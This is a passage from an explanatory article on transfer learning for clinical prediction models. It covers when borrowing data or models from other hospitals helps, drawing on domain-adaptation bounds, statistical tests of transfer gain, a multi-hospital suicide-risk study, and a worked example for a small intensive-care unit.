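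The best penalty for transfer can differ from the best one for the source because the two populations' coefficients can differ in scale. Suppose the part of the target's coefficients that lies in the same direction as the source's is only 0.8 times as large as the source's. Even perfectly estimated source coefficients would then be too large for the target, and a stronger penalty shrinks them toward the right size. If the ratio is above 1, a weaker penalty is better. In a simulation with 500 predictors, 250 source records and 50 target records, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source when the ratio was 0.8, and about 0.7 times when it was 1.2. The proof assumes uncorrelated predictors of equal variance and very large datasets that still have fewer records than predictors.

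Small neural networks showed the same tendency in three experiments, on handwritten digits, photographs and newsgroup posts. Transfer worked best with a penalty 10 to 1,000 times stronger than the best one for the source task. For the digits and photographs, the best penalty for transfer was the strongest Hedges tried, so an even stronger one may work better. A hospital that receives a finished model can't change how it was trained, but it can correct at least part of the same problem by recalibrating the model with a slope below 1.

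Hedges also found that, in his linear setting, the number of target records doesn't affect whether transfer helps, so transfer that helps with 10 records also helps with 10,000. His local-only model uses the same penalty as the transfer model but pulls the coefficients towards zero instead of towards the source. The comparison therefore depends on whether zero or the source is the better guess, and more target data shrink the gain without changing its sign. If the source model has no noise and both fits use at most a vanishingly small penalty, transfer helps when the ratio is above one half, the same threshold that applied to the borrowed effects in the fish surveys. A hospital that chooses the best penalty for each model separately could get a different answer, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the hospital studies in which benefits turned into harm.

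### Few comparisons between methods

Researchers have rarely compared these methods on the same patients, so it is hard to say which one a hospital should choose. Ploddi and colleagues searched for methods that make a clinical model work better in new populations from the start, excluding updating and transfer learning. Their search up to August 2023 found 1,761 articles, and citation searches added more. They included 18 papers, 14 of which proposed or extended a method. They consider the most important task for future research to be testing the methods on simulated and real data under different kinds of shift.

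In the studies reviewed, these methods had mixed results. In one study, combining models from several US databases improved discrimination in a database that none of the models had used, but calibration there was still poor. In another, weighting source patients to resemble the target population consistently improved the AUROC for detecting sepsis but didn't always improve the Brier score. One of the causal methods was more stable than ordinary regression when conditions changed, but the real data in that test were bicycle rental records rather than patient records.

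## Can one tell in advance whether transfer will help?

A hospital can measure the transfer gain by building a local-only model and a transfer model and comparing them on patients whose data were not used to build either. A forecast of the gain is useful only if it needs less local data than this comparison. Researchers have tried to forecast the gain from the distance between two populations, statistical tests, comparisons among many possible sources, and knowledge of causes.

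### Distances between populations

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier h from the source can do in the target:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of target and source patients that h misclassifies. D is a distance between the two populations' predictors. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and ½D is the largest such difference across all pairs. If two of them disagree on 5% of source patients and 25% of target patients, ½D is at least 0.20. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can achieve.

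A hospital can approximate D without outcome data by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the classifier mislabels half of each group, the estimated distance is zero. If it mislabels 30% of each, the estimate of ½D is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.4.

Estimating λ does require target outcomes, and λ captures everything that the distance misses. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have some characteristic X. At the source, everyone with X dies and everyone else survives. At the target, the reverse happens. X is equally common at both hospitals, so D is zero, yet the best source classifier is wrong about every patient at the target. Any classifier that is right about a type of patient at one hospital is wrong about that type at the other, so λ equals 1 and the bound still holds. But without target outcomes, nobody could distinguish these two hospitals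 from a pair between which the model transfers perfectly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need the source.

A better method can't solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, without target outcomes, similar predictors do not guarantee success, even under covariate shift. In one of its examples, source and target patients alternate along the scale of a single predictor. Every source patient has one outcome and every target patient has the other. Since no value occurs in both populations, the risk at a given value never differs between them, yet the best source classifier is wrong about nearly every target patient. The paper also shows that weighting source patients to resemble target patients can greatly reduce the error in one problem and greatly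 increase it in another, even though the available data look the same in both.

Even when λ is small, the bound gives a small hospital no useful figure. With m records from each population and v coefficients, the full version adds an allowance for sampling error of

4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 16 coefficients, 600 records from each hospital and a δ of 0.05, the allowance is about 2.5, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 700,000 records from each. The bound also can't show that transfer is negative, because it is an upper limit on the error of direct transfer and doesn't involve the local-only model.

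Distances may be more useful for ranking sources than for estimating the error. Ben-David and colleagues predicted whether reviews of clothing were favourable, using reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was useless as an estimate. But more distant sources did lead to higher errors, and choosing the weight on the source to minimise an approximate version of the bound gave a low error in practice. They could ignore λ because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product, whereas a hospital cannot be sure that its risk factors relate to the outcome in the same way in another population.

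They also worked out that minimising the bound means ignoring the source completely once the number of target records reaches roughly v/(½D + λ)², if the sampling allowance is small. With 1,601 coefficients and a total divergence of 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 records. Below it, a very small source may still not be worth using. The threshold has the same form as the limit for a single average, s²/d², but it comes from minimising an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

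Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, compared the distance between different hospitals' intensive care data with the change in a model's performance. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays from a database of 179 US hospitals. They trained a logistic regression with 14 predictors at each, using samples of the same size, and applied it at the others. The median change in AUROC was −0.018, with an interquartile range of −0.065 to 0.032. Records differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, including the pairs where the AUROC rose, so a significant difference did not show that a model would do worse. The size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

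Genetic distance was a much better guide to the accuracy of polygenic scores for groups of people. Researchers knew that it should matter because it changes how well one variant tags another. By contrast, a general-purpose distance between two hospitals' records does not distinguish a harmless difference in age from a difference in how doctors decide whom to admit.

### A test of the gain for each patient

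Obst and colleagues turned their formula for the gain from fine-tuning into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the gain for a given patient is zero or negative, so the local-only model is kept unless there is evidence that fine-tuning helps. The difference between the two populations' coefficients is unknown, so the test uses an assumed limit on its size, ρ, measured in standard deviations of the target's noise.

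For a patient who differs from the average in a single direction, the test statistic is

F = (target noise variance / source noise variance) × [(1 − (1 − w)²)/e − ρ²w²] / (w²/E)

As before, w is the weight on the source, and e and E measure how much information the target and source contain about that direction. The square brackets contain the local noise that fine-tuning removes, minus the largest bias that ρ allows. The term w²/E is the noise that the source adds. The hospital uses the fine-tuned model for this patient if F exceeds the upper 5% point of an F distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of target records and the number of source records, each minus the number of coefficients.

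In the earlier example, ten local patients and 100 source patients have a rare condition, and the weight on the source is 0.90. If the noise is equal in both populations, F is 11 when ρ is 0.1, 3.1 when ρ is 0.3, and negative when ρ is 0.35. With 500 local and 5,000 source records, F has to exceed about 1.1. Whether it does depends almost entirely on ρ. The outcomes affect F only through the two noise variances, and F contains no estimate of how much the coefficients differ.

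Obst and colleagues chose ρ by trying values from 0.00001 to 1 and checking how well the test performed on the combined training data. With this method, a small hospital again has the problem of too few records. The test also assumes that the whole difference between the populations could affect the patient in question, which lowers its power, or chance of detecting a real gain.

As the number of fine-tuning steps increases, w shrinks towards zero and F grows without limit, so the test eventually favours transfer for almost everyone. By then the fine-tuned and local models are nearly the same, so a significant result means very little.

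The researchers tried the test on the electricity data described earlier. With only autumn data from the target, using the test to choose a model for each day was always at least as accurate as fine-tuning alone, but only marginally better. In a second case, the source data ran from April to September 2004 and the target data from September to December. Using the test then reduced the typical error by more than 0.02 (on normalised demand) compared with the local-only model, and was nearly as accurate as always choosing the better model.

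The test favoured the source model on warm days and the local model on cold ones. Anyone who knew which months each dataset covered could have made nearly the same choice. The result also comes from a single pair of zones, out of 21 in the dataset. Still, it is the clearest example of a forecast made before the outcomes were known that improved real predictions, and it worked by identifying which cases each dataset covered well.

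### Adding source records until the gain runs out

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, forecast how many source records to use. Their method starts with the target records and considers adding source records in small batches. It estimates each batch's transfer gain by putting the fitted coefficients into a formula for the expected error with and without the source. It accepts the most promising batch if the estimated gain exceeds a small multiple of its standard deviation.

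They derived a strict version that guarantees a less than 5% chance of wrongly accepting harmful records. It requires the estimated gain to be at least 4.4 standard deviations above zero, because the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the estimate's distribution. They consider this too conservative in practice and subtract only 0.01 standard deviations from the estimated gain, instead of 4.4. If the true gain were zero and the estimates fell evenly on either side of it, this looser rule would accept the records almost half the time. It can be used to find the most promising amount to borrow, but it no longer guarantees the 5% limit.

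In simulations with 50 coefficients, the method never did worse than the local-only model. It cut the error substantially when target records were few and the populations were similar, and it matched the local-only model when the populations were very different. With 10,000 records in each population, it improved on the local-only model until the distance between the two sets of coefficients reached about 0.5, and then it stopped borrowing. Pooling all the records would stop helping at a distance of about 0.1 if the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, but the method adds little benefit beyond that point. At a distance of 0.5, under the same assumptions, the best choice is to borrow about 100 of the 10,000 source records, which reduces the error by only 0.5%.

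On two real datasets, emails and Boston house prices, the method and most of its competitors stayed close to the local-only model. For house prices, they generally avoided the losses that pooling caused. Cherkaoui and colleagues suggest that when a linear model is wrong, such methods help mainly by preventing large losses.

The results were weaker for yes-or-no outcomes, which most clinical models predict. Simple pooling did best when the populations were similar, and when they differed enough for pooling to do harm, the other methods performed about as well as the local-only model. The method also needs a separate validation set of about 50 target records, which would contain about five deaths if 10% of patients die.

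### Why tests miss harmful differences

The hospitals that most need to borrow data have the fewest records for checking whether the source is suitable. When the goal is to estimate a single average, a test at the 5% level has only about a 17% chance of detecting a difference between the two populations that is just large enough to cancel the benefit of pooling. It has about a 52% chance of detecting a difference twice that size. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that a source is safe.

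These percentages are the same for 50 local records as for 5,000. More records allow the hospital to detect smaller differences, but smaller differences also become harmful, because the local estimate is more accurate. A mistake does less harm when there are more records, however. A hospital with 5,000 records can ignore the source and lose very little, whereas one with 50 may lose a lot by ignoring a good source or trusting a bad one.

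### Choosing among 27 hospitals

When there are many possible sources, a hospital can check which ones resemble it. In the Connecticut suicide study, Yin and colleagues first screened the sources for each target hospital by cross-validation, much as Tian and Feng do. They then fitted a lasso logistic regression to each hospital's data and measured the distance between two hospitals as the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. Finally, they used a clustering algorithm to group hospitals that were a small distance apart.

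The final model adds a stage to the two-step lasso correction. It corrects the common coefficients first with data from the target's own group, then with the target's records alone. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten random splits of each hospital's records.

| | Median of 27 hospitals | Hospital with 29 attempts | Smallest hospital (15 attempts) | Hospital with the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
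| Local-only | 0.753 | 0.674 | 0.442 | 0.500 |
| Transfer without groups | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.720 | 0.598 or more |
| Transfer with groups | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.568 |

Transfer with groups beat the local-only model at 25 of the 27 hospitals and beat transfer without groups at 21. Most of the improvement at the smallest hospital came from using data from other hospitals, and grouping added a further 0.04. The figures for that hospital are rough because each test set held only a fifth of its 15 attempts, or three. A method adapted from Trans-Lasso got most of the benefit without grouping, with a median AUROC of 0.795.

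Grouping did harm at the hospital with the lowest rate of attempts. Transfer without groups scored at least 0.598 at every hospital, and grouping lowered this hospital's score by at least 0.03. This was probably because its own records were too sparse to show which hospitals it resembled. Its local model gave every patient the same risk in all ten splits, which suggests that the lasso had set every predictor's coefficient to zero. Its distance from any other hospital would then depend only on how large the other's coefficients were. Yin and colleagues proved that their method finds the right groups when every hospital's coefficients are accurate enough and the groups are far enough apart, but the coefficients are not accurate enough at the hospitals that most need help.

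The study also mapped which hospitals the method chose as sources for one another and found two communities. One has 14 hospitals, mostly in central, northern and eastern Connecticut, with attempt rates of 0.21% to 1.07%. The other has 13, mostly along the southwestern coast, with rates of 0.07% to 0.39%. The state's two largest health systems each have hospitals in both communities, so common ownership would have been a poor guide to which hospitals could help each other. The split by attempt rate may reflect real differences in risk, but it may also arise partly because a lasso shrinks coefficients more when events are fewer.

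Transfer helped at 25 of the 27 hospitals, so a forecast that it would help at every hospital would have been wrong only twice. A more elaborate forecast would have to improve on that by identifying the two exceptions in advance, and the study did not test whether anything could have done so.

### Forecasts from causal knowledge

Causal knowledge can in principle explain why populations differ, which distances do not. Singh and colleagues used the Fast Causal Inference algorithm to look for causes of the differences between their hospitals. The algorithm checks which variables remain associated after accounting for others and uses this to rule causal arrows in or out, while allowing for unrecorded common causes. The researchers included the hospital as a variable, so an arrow from the hospital to a blood test would mean that the test's distribution changes directly with the hospital, not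 just because the patients' other characteristics do.

The hospital affected all 14 predictors directly or indirectly. It directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory tests. Region, size and teaching status explained only some of the variation between hospitals. Race, which was not a predictor in the models, directly affected nine of the predictors, and four of those also varied between hospitals. The researchers suggest that this is why errors differed between racial groups. The share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by about nine percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and everyone else, but the AUROC did not reflect this difference.

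These findings explain differences in the data but not necessarily the lost performance, because covariate shift alone can leave a model's predicted risks correct. Singh and colleagues did not test whether removing or correcting the affected predictors would restore performance. Some of the loss may have come from overfitting, because at typical mortality rates each model had only about 60 to 140 deaths to learn from. When the team grouped hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 records, the median fall in AUROC shrank from 0.018 to 0.001. The larger sample would have helped, and greater variety among patients may have too.

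Later work has come closer to forecasting whether transfer will help, but has not yet done so. Van Amsterdam's prediction about prognostic and diagnostic models agreed with published validation studies, but it concerned changes in performance, not whether transfer beats local training. Fehr and colleagues confirmed causal predictions only in simulated data. Evidence is mixed on whether physiological outcomes transfer better than organisational ones. No published study appears to have used a causal diagram to forecast the gain from transfer between real hospitals and then measured the actual gain.

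Such a study would be easy to design. For each pair of hospitals and each outcome, doctors would write down which mechanisms differ and whether they expect transfer to help. Researchers would then train the local-only and transfer models and check whether the doctors were right more often than if they had always predicted a gain.

### A hospital with 60 recorded deaths

Suppose a small hospital has records of 600 intensive-care patients, of whom 60 died in hospital. A large hospital offers it a logistic regression with 15 predictors, including kidney function, the number of blood tests on the first day, and whether the patient came from another hospital.

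Before comparing predictions with outcomes, the small hospital's doctors should check that both hospitals define death in hospital in the same way and record every predictor in the same units and over the same period. Then they can ask why each predictor is associated with death. Poor kidney function is dangerous anywhere, but the number of blood tests depends on staff habits, and arrival from another hospital may indicate severe illness at the large hospital and recovery at the small one. The doctors should also ask whether the two hospitals treat similar patients differently. If the small hospital sends its sickest patients elsewhere, their deaths won't appear in its records.

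The doctors should write down what they expect. Here they might predict that the model will rank most patients well but overestimate risk for those who arrive from another hospital.

Cross-validation makes better use of the hospital's data than a single test set, because every patient is used for testing in turn. Holding out a third of the patients would leave only 20 deaths for testing, and by a standard formula an AUROC of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.06. The hospital can instead divide the patients into five parts with 12 deaths each, and repeat the process with different random divisions. All of a patient's stays should be in the same part, and each part should include every season. The hospital has to make every modeling choice, such as the strength of a penalty, using only the training parts.

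These are the models to compare:

| Model | Numbers estimated from local data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk for everyone | 1 | Shows whether any model is worth using |
| Source model unchanged | 0 | Tests direct transfer |
| Source model with a new intercept | 1 | Corrects the overall level of risk |
| Source model with a new intercept and slope | 2 | Also corrects the spread of risks |
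| Local regression, weights penalised towards zero | 16 | Local-only baseline |
| Same regression, weights penalised towards the source's | 16 | Gives the transfer gain when compared with the baseline |

The hospital should compare log loss and calibration as well as the AUROC. Even with all 60 deaths, it can detect only large differences. The standard error of one model's AUROC is about 0.035. For the difference between two models tested on the same patients, it would be about 0.02 if their scores correlate at 0.8. A gain would have to exceed roughly 0.04 to be distinguishable from chance, and many measured gains from transfer between hospitals are smaller.

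The result will therefore probably be inconclusive, so the hospital needs a default. The best one is the source model with its intercept and slope re-estimated from local data. With 30 to 60 events, transfer beat local training in most of the studies that tested it, and this version estimates only two numbers locally, each with a standard error of about 0.14 on the log-odds scale. The local estimate of a weight for a condition that 10% of patients have would have a standard error of about 0.43, too large to show whether the source's weight is wrong. The hospital should abandon the default if the local-only model is clearly better, or if the new slope is close to zero, which would mean that the source model has almost no ability to predict who dies there.

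The hospital should also check the group the doctors were worried about. Suppose 80 patients came from another hospital, and the recalibrated model predicts 20 deaths among them, but only 11 died. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Because the doctors named this group beforehand, the gap is reasonable evidence that the weight is wrong, even with only 80 patients. If the hospital had instead searched 15 such groups for a discrepancy, it would have had about a one in three chance of finding a gap this large by luck.

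The hospital could then re-estimate that one weight, with a penalty that keeps it near the source's value unless the local data clearly support a different one. A better solution is to start recording how ill these patients are when they arrive. If deaths continue at 30 a year, the hospital can test the model on the next year's patients, whose data will not have been used in any of these choices.
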